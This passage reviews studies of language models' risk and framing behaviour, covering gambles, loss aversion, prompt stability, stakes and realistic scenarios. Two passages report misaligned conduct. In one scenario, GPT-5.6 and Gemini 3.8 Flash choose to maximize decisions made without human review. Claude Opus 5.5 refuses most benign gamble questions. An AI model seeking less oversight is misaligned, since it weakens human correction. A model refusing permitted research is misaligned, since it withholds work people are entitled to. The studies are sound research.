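*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that stating a probability as a gain or as a loss shifted the recommendations of all seven models tested in high-stakes cases. Paraphrasing the questions left the average shift unchanged. But *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found that editing a famous problem reversed the framing effect in one decision model. Loss wording raised the probability the model assigned to the risky option by 34 percentage points in the original problem and lowered it by 11 in the edited version. Some framing effects may therefore come from the model's memory of published experiments.

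*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) avoided this problem by inventing new scenarios. Each offered a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, all with the same expected value. Payne tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, and the reasoning model o3, 25 times per version. The effects of framing varied greatly between scenarios. In a championship game, the models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when behind and almost never when level. In a border dispute, they chose to negotiate, the safe option, 68% of the time in the gain version and 25% in the loss version. In a business merger, the framing made almost no difference. In a career decision, the effect reversed, and the models chose the safe option 87% of the time when facing decline and 42% when facing opportunity.

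Payne concludes that prospect theory often predicts the models' choices and that military stories produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The results only partly support this. The sports story produced by far the largest effect, but its two versions describe different situations, so the effect is not purely due to framing. One team is level with two minutes left and the other is 15 points behind. A coach who is 15 points down gains nothing from a certain half-point, so a desperate play makes sense without any bias. The career versions also describe different situations, since one involves an industry with widespread layoffs and the other a field with room to grow.

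Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in bare mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. Both models declared the three options equally good in nearly every run. Payne takes this as evidence that the bias lies in the language. But Payne's prompt defined value as the change in points and requested the action with the highest expected value. This amounted to an instruction to be risk-neutral, and the models correctly found that the options tied. When Payne required them to pick one anyway, both always picked the certain option. This could reflect a preference for certainty, which o3 sometimes gave as its reason, or position bias, because the certain option was listed first.

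### Loss aversion and small probabilities

An experimenter can measure loss aversion by holding a possible gain fixed and varying the possible loss. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses lotteries with a gain of $6. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its loss-aversion coefficient λ is between 6/5 and 6/4, or about 1.35.

Bini and colleagues asked only about the coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted it, while Claude 3 Opus turned it down in 66% of runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 88%. Newer models show much less loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 1.96 for humans in a recent meta-analysis.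 Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount and at most 10% when it was lower. This may be part of a broader shift toward risk neutrality in newer models.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how happy or unhappy each outcome would make them. Eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles, so their stated feelings were a poor predictor of their choices. In the auctions in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), loss wording made models bid even further below the best bid than they already did, the opposite of what simple loss aversion would predict.

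Probability weighting is the part of prospect theory with the least support in the four main models that Bini and colleagues tested. On the questions about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning or losing $5,000, none of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the pair of answers typical of people in any of 100 runs. They therefore did not reproduce the fourfold pattern, although three of them reproduced the reversal at even odds perfectly. If those three were simply copying human choices, it is hard to see why they would copy one famous result and not the other.

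### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

The gambles are from a set of sixteen questions. Six concern preferences, including the three from prospect theory, and ten concern beliefs, where probability theory usually gives a correct answer. One belief question describes two hospitals, with about 45 births a day in one and 15 in the other, and asks which recorded more days when over 60% of the babies were boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more, but people often say there is no difference.

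Bini and colleagues compared a large model with a smaller one and a predecessor in each of four model families. They labelled an answer rational if it fit expected utility theory and correct probabilistic reasoning, and human-like if it matched the usual human mistake. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

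The pattern held on average across the model families. The newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give a human-like answer about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer about beliefs. The large models were also 33 points less likely than smaller models of the same generation to be rational about preferences, and 24 points more likely to be rational about beliefs. Two tasks from experimental finance gave similar results. The larger models forecast the next value of a random series more accurately. But when they decided how much to invest in a stock, visually striking movements in its price chart influenced them more, as such movements also influence people.

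Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find correct answers. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Their evidence about size is also weaker than their evidence about beliefs. The increase in human-like preferences from smaller to larger models was not statistically significant, and the study used only six preference questions. They also count GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, though it came out later and scored slightly higher on the knowledge test they report.

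### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were widely used systems from major developers, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other 13 were open-weight models from the Qwen and Olmo families, and six of those were versions of Olmo 3 saved partway through post-training. Everyone chose between the same three pairs of gambles:

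| Option A | Expected value of A | Option B | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the same amounts were losses. The experimenters varied the order of the options, the way they presented the probabilities and whether they asked for an explanation. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times. The experimenters then correlated the models' choices with those of the human group and a risk-neutral chooser.

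The leading models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the risk-neutral chooser, while the correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For people, the correlation was 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Neither group of models closely matched people's choices. The highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, in the conversational group.

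The open models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each come in a conversational version and a version trained in mathematical reasoning. In all three pairs, the reasoning version chose more like the risk-neutral chooser. These pairs are the best evidence that reasoning training matters, because the two versions in each are roughly the same size. Size had a separate effect, with larger models generally closer than smaller ones both to people and to the risk-neutral chooser.

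Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, more so than people, while reasoning models were not. But their loss versions change the payoffs, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's two questions describe the same final outcomes in different words. Also, a chooser whose preference flips completely when gains become losses gets the highest score on their measure of consistency. Risk-neutral choosers do this, but so do people who take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, as prospect theory predicts. Someone who takes the safer option both times gets the lowest possible score. A low score may therefore reflect steady caution, and a high score doesn't show that a model is immune to framing in Kahneman and Tversky's sense.

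#### Described and experienced probabilities

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. Ge and colleagues tested this in language models by replacing the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. All the leading models became less like a risk-neutral chooser and more like people. The change was modest for the leading reasoning models, dramatic for the leading conversational models, and large for most of the open reasoning models. People moved the other way, toward expected value.

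Some of this gap may come from the lists. A payoff with a 10% chance is missing from about one in eight lists of 20, and in the first pair of gambles the difference in expected value is far too small to detect in 20 or even 100 draws. A model could therefore respond sensibly to the list and still make choices that differ from a benchmark based on the true odds. Many models chose more rationally with 100 payoffs than with 20, which fits this explanation.

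#### Asking for an explanation

Ge and colleagues asked models for a letter alone, a letter with one sentence of explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence brought most conversational models closer to expected value. Asking for mathematics often worked less well than asking for a sentence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with no explanation. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. The prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify its choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order matters, so the results are little evidence of how conversational models behave when they must reason before choosing.

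#### Fitted parameters

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. With stated probabilities, the estimate of σ was 0.87 for both people and GPT-5.1, and the estimate of γ was 0.79 for people and 0.81 for GPT-5.1, which would suggest nearly identical attitudes to risk. But they differed in decisiveness, or how reliably they chose the option with the higher fitted value. Human choices in the loss versions were close to random, while GPT-5.1's followed the fitted values almost perfectly.

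But three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate the parameters reliably, so the raw choices are much better evidence than these estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the human σ runs from 0.32 to 3.59, and GPT-5.1's estimate of 0.87 lies outside its own interval of 1.28 to 1.35. A second version of the formula gave a human σ of 0.04, which would mean extreme risk aversion.

### More human-like or more rational?

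Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models choose more like people, while Ge and colleagues found that models with reasoning training choose more like expected-value maximisers. Part of the conflict arises because the two papers judge rationality by different standards. Bini and colleagues count a model that always takes the sure thing as rational, because expected utility theory allows risk aversion, but the same model does badly against Ge and colleagues' risk-neutral benchmark.

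The type of model explains more. All twelve models that Bini and colleagues tested were conversational, so their results don't show how reasoning training affects preferences. Greater size could make conversational models' preferences more human-like, while reasoning training could make preferences less so. But the effect of size is uncertain, since GPT-4o showed a smaller framing gap than GPT-4o mini in Chandramouli and Gernand's test.

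Model type can't explain everything, because Payne's reasoning models were about as sensitive to the story as the others. The championship effect was 1.64 for o3 and 1.84 for GPT-4o, out of a maximum of 2. Thinking did not consistently reduce Claude Sonnet 4's effects either. In one military scenario, o3 worked out that all three options had the same expected value and then chose the middle one to signal resolve.

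That example suggests that the task matters too. Payne's options always have equal expected value, as do the sure $500 and the coin flip, so a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between them and may choose based on the wording. Ge and colleagues' pairs never tie. In the first pair, option A's expected value is only about 1% higher, yet a model whose choices correlate almost perfectly with the benchmark must have responded even to that difference. Marks and Vollberg's experiment contains both kinds of choice. Most of their models followed expected value when it favored one option, and usually took the sure amount when it didn't. Reasoning models may therefore follow expected value when it favors one option, and show human-like habits mainly when the options tie.

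Two of the older conversational models usually refused a coin flip that would win $110 or lose $100, even though its expected value is positive. They seem to have given the possible loss more weight than the slightly larger gain, which fewer of the newer models do.

A model's age probably matters less than its type or the task. The Qwen3-30B versions behave differently despite being from the same generation, and Chandramouli and Gernand found large framing gaps in models from both 2024 and 2025. A decisive test would give current reasoning models the same facts in gain and loss wording, once with equal expected values and once with a small advantage for one option. If ties explain the framing effect, it should appear only when the expected values are equal.

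### Telling a model to choose rationally

The simplest of several methods Bini and colleagues tried for correcting the biases was a one-sentence prompt asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3 percentage points. A prompt to answer as an ordinary retail investor lowered it by 3.9 points. Both effects are small, given that the four main models gave mostly human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions.

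More detailed prompts did not help on the prospect-theory questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no reliable effect. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, made rational answers 29 percentage points less common than with the one-sentence prompt alone. Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Alternatively, the summary's account of how people answer such questions may have influenced the models more than the warning did.

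By contrast, models followed Payne's mathematical prompt almost perfectly. One difference is that Payne specified exactly what to maximise. The four-step procedure called for a utility function with diminishing returns but didn't provide one, so each model still had to decide how much risk to accept. To make a model risk-neutral, telling it to maximise expected value would probably work better than telling it to "be rational", which leaves its attitude to risk open.

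## Gambles: stability across prompts, stakes, beneficiaries and model generations

A model's measured attitude to risk predicts its other choices only if it carries over to them, so researchers test for stability and consistency. A model is stable if it makes the same choices when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as a paraphrase. It is consistent if it shows the same preference when something more substantial changes, such as the size of the stakes or who receives the money. Instability is a defect, but inconsistency may be reasonable, since a good adviser takes more care with a pension than with a $10 bet. Even so, inconsistency makes a short test a poor guide to other decisions.

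The broadest study of both is *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, by Luhan Mikaelson and three colleagues at the research organization Rethink Priorities. They find that newer models are mostly more stable, more consistent and closer to risk-neutral than older ones. They suggest that all three trends arise because newer models calculate expected value and then act on it. If so, these experiments measure the use of that procedure more than a preference for or against risk.

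### Why a risk-neutral model scores 9.5

In the basic question, the model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with nothing otherwise, and a sure number of tokens. (These tokens are points in a game, not the pieces of words that a model predicts.) The sure amount takes each whole number from 5 to 15, and the model answers each of the eleven versions 50 times. The experimenters fit a curve to the share of sure choices and take the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50% as the certainty equivalent.

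A risk-neutral model can score about 9.5 even though the gamble's expected value is 10, because the score depends on how the model breaks ties. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount at 11, but at 10 the two options are equal. If it always takes the sure tokens at 10, the share of sure choices jumps from 0% at 9 to 100% at 10, and the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between. Choosing at random at 10 would give a score of 10, and always gambling there would give 10.5.

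Models tend to choose a certain option over an equally good gamble, as GPT-4o and o3 did in Payne's experiment. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, a model did so in all 1,000 answers to an edited problem, whichever option came first.

So a score of 9.5 means only that the model switched somewhere between 9 and 10. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as mildly averse to bare gambles. On the widest gambles, both models switched at 47.5% of the way from the worst outcome to the best, which is equivalent to 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 20. Their mild aversion may therefore come entirely from the tie-break.

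The experimenters gave the token question to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations to look for a trend. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 would give up almost a quarter of the gamble's expected value to avoid the risk, while GPT-5.6 would give up almost nothing. The smaller models changed less steadily. The nano models fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, and the mini models rose from 7.23 to 10.02 within one generation. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of the risk-neutral score.

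### Rewording the question

The experimenters also varied the response format, the order of the options, whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, and whether they asked for an explanation first or for the answer alone. The OpenAI models became less sensitive to these changes from one generation to the next, with a few reversals among the smaller models. In every generation, larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones.

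Four current models also received 37 structural and 31 semantic variants of the prompt. (The paper's appendix seems to list only 31 structural variants, including the original.) A structural variant rewrites the question, for instance by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times", putting the options in a table, or adopting the tone of a legal contract, a drill sergeant or a detective novel. A semantic variant adds one sentence, which might mention that most people choose the certain amount, that the user's poker group will see the answer, or that it is a Tuesday.

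| Model | Same prompt repeated | Response format | Option order | Amounts together or separate | Structural variants | Semantic variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.431 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

All figures are in tokens. The first column gives a standard deviation, and the others give the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents, so a higher figure means less stability. Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models. One sentence in the paper calls it substantially more stable than the others, but this is evidently a mistake, because the sentences after it describe the same figures as instability.

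The zeros for rewording slightly understate how much answers varied, because the two columns for variants exclude the fifth of the wordings that varied most. However, some variants give a model a legitimate reason to change its answer. Two structural variants include the goal of maximizing tokens, which is close to an instruction to be risk-neutral, and one semantic variant includes a promise that tokens convert to compute credits. Some of the changes in Opus 5's answers could therefore be sensible. But its certainty equivalent also moved by almost one token when only the order of the options changed, which no risk preference can justify.

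### Stakes from $10 to $10 million

In the stakes experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which rose from $10 to $10 million. The models compared each gamble with 41 sure amounts. Claude Sonnet 5's risk premium went from about −10% at the lowest stakes to −24% at the highest, where the model would accept a sure $7.6 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Over the same range, the premium went from about −5% to −15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to about −8% for GPT-5.6.

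With constant relative risk aversion, the premium would be the same at every scale, at −13% if r is 1 and −25% if r is 2. But a rising premium can be rational. Suppose a woman has $100,000 in savings and her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth. She is nearly risk-neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average, because it hardly affects her wealth. For a gamble worth $10 million on average, her premium is −13%, because the outcome determines nearly everything she will own. A model has no savings, but it may answer as if it were choosing for someone who does.

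Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The models may be imitating people, or post-training may make them more cautious as the consequences grow. One problem with the imitation explanation is that the models' dollars are hypothetical, and Holt and Laury's subjects did not become more cautious when hypothetical prizes were larger. The models could still be imitating what people write about large sums.

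Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every scale. They were not consistently neutral in a separate set of bare gambles with expected values of $4 to $200. In that set, Llama 4 Maverick valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at only about $123, and Qwen3-8B preferred even the smallest sure amount on the list to a gamble that could pay nothing. Both models may have looked neutral in the stakes test because its prompt stated the gamble's expected value.

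### Choosing for a person or another AI

The next experiment used the token gamble again but varied who would receive the tokens. The model chose for itself, for a human or for another language model. In the last two cases, the prompt included an instruction to estimate what the recipient would prefer.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
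| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

When Opus 5 chose for a person, its certainty equivalent was 7.98 tokens for a gamble that pays 10 on average, so it was almost evenly split between the gamble and a sure 8 tokens. Its risk premium was (7.98 − 10) / 10, or about −20%. By comparison, a risk-neutral model scores −5% on this ladder.

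Five models (Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2) treated recipients differently by more than chance would explain, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person. Opus 5 was more cautious with its own tokens than with another AI's, while Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were less cautious with their own. Some of these differences are smaller than one token, the step between neighboring questions. A model can show such a difference by taking one particular amount more often, without changing its usual answer at any other amount.

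When a model chooses cautiously for people, it may be reflecting their risk aversion rather than its own. Most people are risk-averse, so a model that estimates a stranger's preferences, as instructed, should score below 9.5. By that standard, the four models that gave the same answers for every recipient did worse at the task, although they look better on a measure of consistency. They may have treated more tokens as better for anyone, or compared the numbers without considering the recipient.

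### Adding a consequence

The experimenters then told the models what the tokens were for. When a model chose for itself or another AI, the final number of tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores the recipient got, or how strongly its future answers would be steered toward helpful and aligned behavior. When it chose for a person, each token was worth $10. Mikaelson and colleagues did not deliver any of these rewards or try to convince the models that anyone would, so the choices are still stated preferences, though about a more concrete reward.

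Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain token question, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were toward caution. GPT-5.6 was the only model that showed no reliable change. Most of the changes were small, and only two exceeded one token. Both came from Opus 5 when steering was at stake, where its choices shifted by 1.06 tokens for itself and 1.18 for another AI. Money had no reliable effect on Opus 5's choices for a person, which were already cautious.

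Models were more cautious when gambling for steering than for GPU cores in all six comparisons that showed a reliable difference. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that steering changes a model's behavior directly, while GPU cores are only a resource. The two rewards may also differ in how much the last few tokens are worth. A model that loses the gamble gets no steering toward good behavior, and it might consider that much worse than a moderate amount, without caring much about the difference between a moderate amount and the maximum.

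### Realistic scenarios

Thirteen short scenarios replaced the game with decisions about subjects such as crops, medical treatment, a subway extension or an AI system's own computing power. Each still offered a choice between a sure result and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Most models remained close to risk-neutral in most scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six, with premiums below −20%, while GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in the one about a pension fund.

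In the pension scenario, the manager of teachers' retirement savings chooses between a fund with a sure annual return and one that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. The experimenters treat a sure 7%, the average of 12% and 2%, as the risk-neutral switching point, but this ignores compounding. Over ten years the risky fund multiplies the savings by 3.11 or 1.22, which averages 2.16, and a sure fund would have to return 8% a year to match that. Even a risk-averse manager with logarithmic utility would require 6.9%. In sample answers, GPT-5.6 accepted a sure 5.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 5%, so they were even more cautious than the 7% benchmark suggests.

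Their explanations mention the duty to protect retirees and the harm a shortfall would do. Opus 5 gives the same reasons at greater length, but they don't determine its choice. In two separate runs offering a sure 5%, it chose the sure fund once, arguing that a risk aversion of about 5 favored it, and the risky fund once, arguing that even a risk aversion of 10 favored the gamble.

The largest effect of any scenario was on Opus 5's choice between two oversight systems. One would let it make a fixed number of decisions per 100 without human review, and the other would allow either 80 or 10 with equal probability. In one run, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, which averages 45. It explained that it does not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 tried to maximize the number and chose the gamble over a guaranteed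 34.

A certainty equivalent measures risk aversion only if the chooser wants more of whatever the gamble offers. If a model is content with little autonomy, it gives up nothing it cares about by accepting a smaller guaranteed amount, so Opus 5's answer does not by itself show an extreme dislike of risk. The same doubt applies to several other scenarios about AI systems, including the one about a model's influence, where Opus 5 was also unusually cautious.

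Because the scenarios use such different units, the experimenters first measured each model's choices on bare gambles of similar size and spread, then calculated how far each scenario moved the model from that baseline. Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each moved in at most one of the 21 conditions, which comprise thirteen scenarios and eight token conditions. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios, but none of the token conditions moved it noticeably. No model was clearly risk-averse in some conditions and clearly risk-seeking in others.

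### Refusals by Opus 5.5

The experimenters also ran the tests on the newer Claude Opus 5.5, but it refused so often that they left it out of the analysis. It refused every time the tokens were for itself, even when the choice had no consequence. It refused 69% of the time when choosing for a person, and least often when choosing for another AI. In the scenarios, it refused 70% of the questions about AI systems and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 questions.

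Mikaelson and colleagues at one point describe Opus 5.5's refusals as more extreme risk aversion, but their data better fit their other interpretation, that the refusals are reactions to wording. In the oversight scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, although the decision was the same. It also refused some bare gambles up to a third of the time, with no relation to their size or spread. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reason. A refusal also selects neither option, so it can't count as a choice of the safe one. Averaging only the answered questions would also be misleading, because the filter removed some kinds of question far more often than others.

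### Do newer models simply calculate?

If newer models compare expected values and pick the larger, they will be risk-neutral. They will also be stable without having any settled attitude to risk, because the calculation gives the same result however the question is phrased. Results from older OpenAI models support this. Their choices were closer to expected value when they could explain their reasoning first and when they saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the comparison easier. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested stayed close to expected value and, unlike the conversational models, were almost unaffected by the order of the options.

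Most of the current models switch from always gambling to always taking the sure amount within one step, which is also what someone comparing two numbers would do. People switch gradually, and so do Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in several conditions.

Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and examined the models' explanations. They collected 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, along with a sample in which it chose the higher one. Two other language models classified the reasons without being told which model had written each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

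The older models could calculate expected value. Most stated one in at least 93% of the answers that went against it, and calculation errors explained at most 5% of any model's departures, except in the GLM family, where they explained up to 11%. Older models were more likely to weigh the story above the numbers. Even among answers that followed expected value, newer models in all seven families were more likely to ignore the story completely. In the GPT family, the share of these answers that ignored it rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more inclined to act on expected value, which older models could already calculate.

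That conclusion fits the scenarios better than the token question. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57 on a bare gamble, where there was no story to outweigh the numbers. The GPT family is also the one where calculation became more common, with GPT-4o stating an expected value in 54% of its answers and GPT-5.6 in 94%. So the GPT models may have changed in two ways, calculating more often on bare gambles and attending less to context in the scenarios. Both inferences rely on the models' explanations, which may not reflect what produced a choice.

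The trend also does not hold for every model family. Context shifted the choices of the older models in 65 of 131 usable conditions and those of the newer models in 43 of 141. The count fell from 39 to three or four for Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek combined, but rose from 26 to about 40 for Llama, Kimi and GLM. One reason for the rise is that the newer Llama and GLM models are more cautious than their predecessors on bare gambles but close to neutral in the scenarios, so the two kinds of question now give different results. GLM-5.2 is the most cautious of the current models on bare gambles, and the only one of the seven newer models that departs from expected value more often than its predecessor.

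The effect of stakes is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The prompt in that experiment stated the gamble's expected value, so the models did not have to calculate it, yet GPT-5.6 became more cautious as the amounts grew. So did Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most stable model in the rewording tests. In the pension scenario, both models could also state the expected return but still chose a lower one. They seem to follow expected value unless something in the question, such as very large sums or other people's savings, suggests that they should not.

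Not every leading model converges on expected value. Opus 5 calculates it but treats it as one consideration among several, and its answers may be unstable because it has to weigh those considerations again each time. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this idea with extra scenarios in which models tended to be cautious. When a bad outcome triggered a stated, irreversible consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, rewording the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the range between the worst and best outcomes. When the prompt left the model to decide how bad the outcome was, rewording moved it by 15% to 24%. A model can therefore be both cautious and stable if the situation suggests one clear rule. A bare gamble most readily suggests maximizing expected value.

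### Risk without stated odds

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks that, like most decisions outside a laboratory, didn't state the odds. In the first, the model flew a drone across a grid of obstacles in unpredictable wind. In the second, it watched a simulated patient's vital signs change and assigned a level of urgency. In the third, it divided a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility after seeing their recent prices. Six models completed each task 100 times, and 100 people did all three.

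In each trial, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They fitted a curve showing how aggressive the decisions were at each level of perceived danger, and used its average height as the measure of risk attitude. This method distinguishes a model that fails to notice a danger from one that notices it and goes ahead anyway.

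| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The ranks run from 1, the most cautious, to 6. The five models other than Grok 4 are in the same order in every task, and Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement among them on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. With Grok 4 included, W is about 0.62, which is not statistically significant.

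The researchers excluded Grok 4 after seeing the results, which usually makes a finding suspect. Grok 4 was less consistent within tasks than the other models, which partly justifies the exclusion. But Qwen3 Max's danger ratings for identical drone flights varied twice as much as Grok 4's, and the researchers kept Qwen3 Max. Even so, the matching rankings are unlikely to be due to chance. Five models ranked at random would fall in the same order in all three tasks once in 14,400 tries. If the researchers could drop any one of the six models, that probability rises to at most 6 in 14,400, or 1 in 2,400. The triage and investment rankings also match perfectly with Grok 4 included.

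Six models are too few to establish how common exceptions are. Grok 4 was the most cautious in two tasks but the most aggressive in the third. If the six were a random sample of all models, one exception among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, so testing a seventh model on investments would give little basis for trusting it with a drone.

The drone task may be flawed. The researchers counted a flight as cautious if the model often moved up or down in the wind, and as aggressive if it mostly moved forward. But the wind blew only horizontally, so moving up or down could not correct for it. Such moves might instead be a way around obstacles or a sign of confusion. The models also rated the danger after the flight, when a bad route could have made the conditions seem worse. Grok 4's reversal and the other models' ranks in this task could therefore reflect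 how well they navigate.

Sun and colleagues also report that the models occupy a narrow band within the human range, and attribute this to post-training. A sample of six usually spans a smaller range than a sample of a hundred, so some of the narrowness is expected. People also had at most 15 minutes per task, which probably made their individual estimates noisier and the human range wider. In the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026), Jing Du, who led the research, describes the variation among models as large, like that among people. That article also covers the group's newer benchmark, so Du may be describing a different set of models.

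In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) also found stable differences between models, using 50 models in economic tasks. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) found them in poker in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Each model kept its own style, from conservative to aggressive, against most mixes of opponents. Human consistency is a low standard for comparison, since a large study cited in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that people's behavior in one risk task was only weakly related to their behavior in another.

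Sun and colleagues' results are compatible with the expected-value explanation, because their tasks gave the models no simple expected value to calculate. Models that agree when the odds are stated may still differ when they have to judge the risk themselves. The two studies also use different standards of consistency. Sun and colleagues tested only whether models kept their rank relative to one another, which a model can do even if its own caution varies widely from task to task.

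The differences between developers may persist across model generations. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious than Google's Gemini 3 Pro in all three of Sun and colleagues' tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro was more cautious than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The newer Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 came in the same order when Mikaelson and colleagues raised the stakes to $10 million. Three developers would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. A better test would give one set of models the triage and investment tasks twice, with and without the odds. If the models differ only when the odds are missing, they probably have different attitudes to risk that don't show in a bare gamble because they calculate the answer.

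## Time: smaller-sooner against larger-later rewards

When a question states a gamble's odds, a model can calculate the expected value, and many newer models choose by it. A model cannot calculate in the same way whether to take $100 today or $110 next year, because the answer depends on the chooser's discount rate or on the interest a bank would pay, and the question usually states neither. Experiments on time might therefore reveal more about a model's own attitude than experiments on gambles do, but only if a delay matters to the model.

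### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The standard account, which Paul Samuelson formalized in 1937, is exponential discounting. A reward A that arrives after a delay t has the present value

V = A / (1 + δ)^t

where δ is the discount rate per period. Each extra period of delay lowers the value by the same proportion. The main alternative is hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kt)

Here k is the discount rate, and each extra period matters less than the one before.

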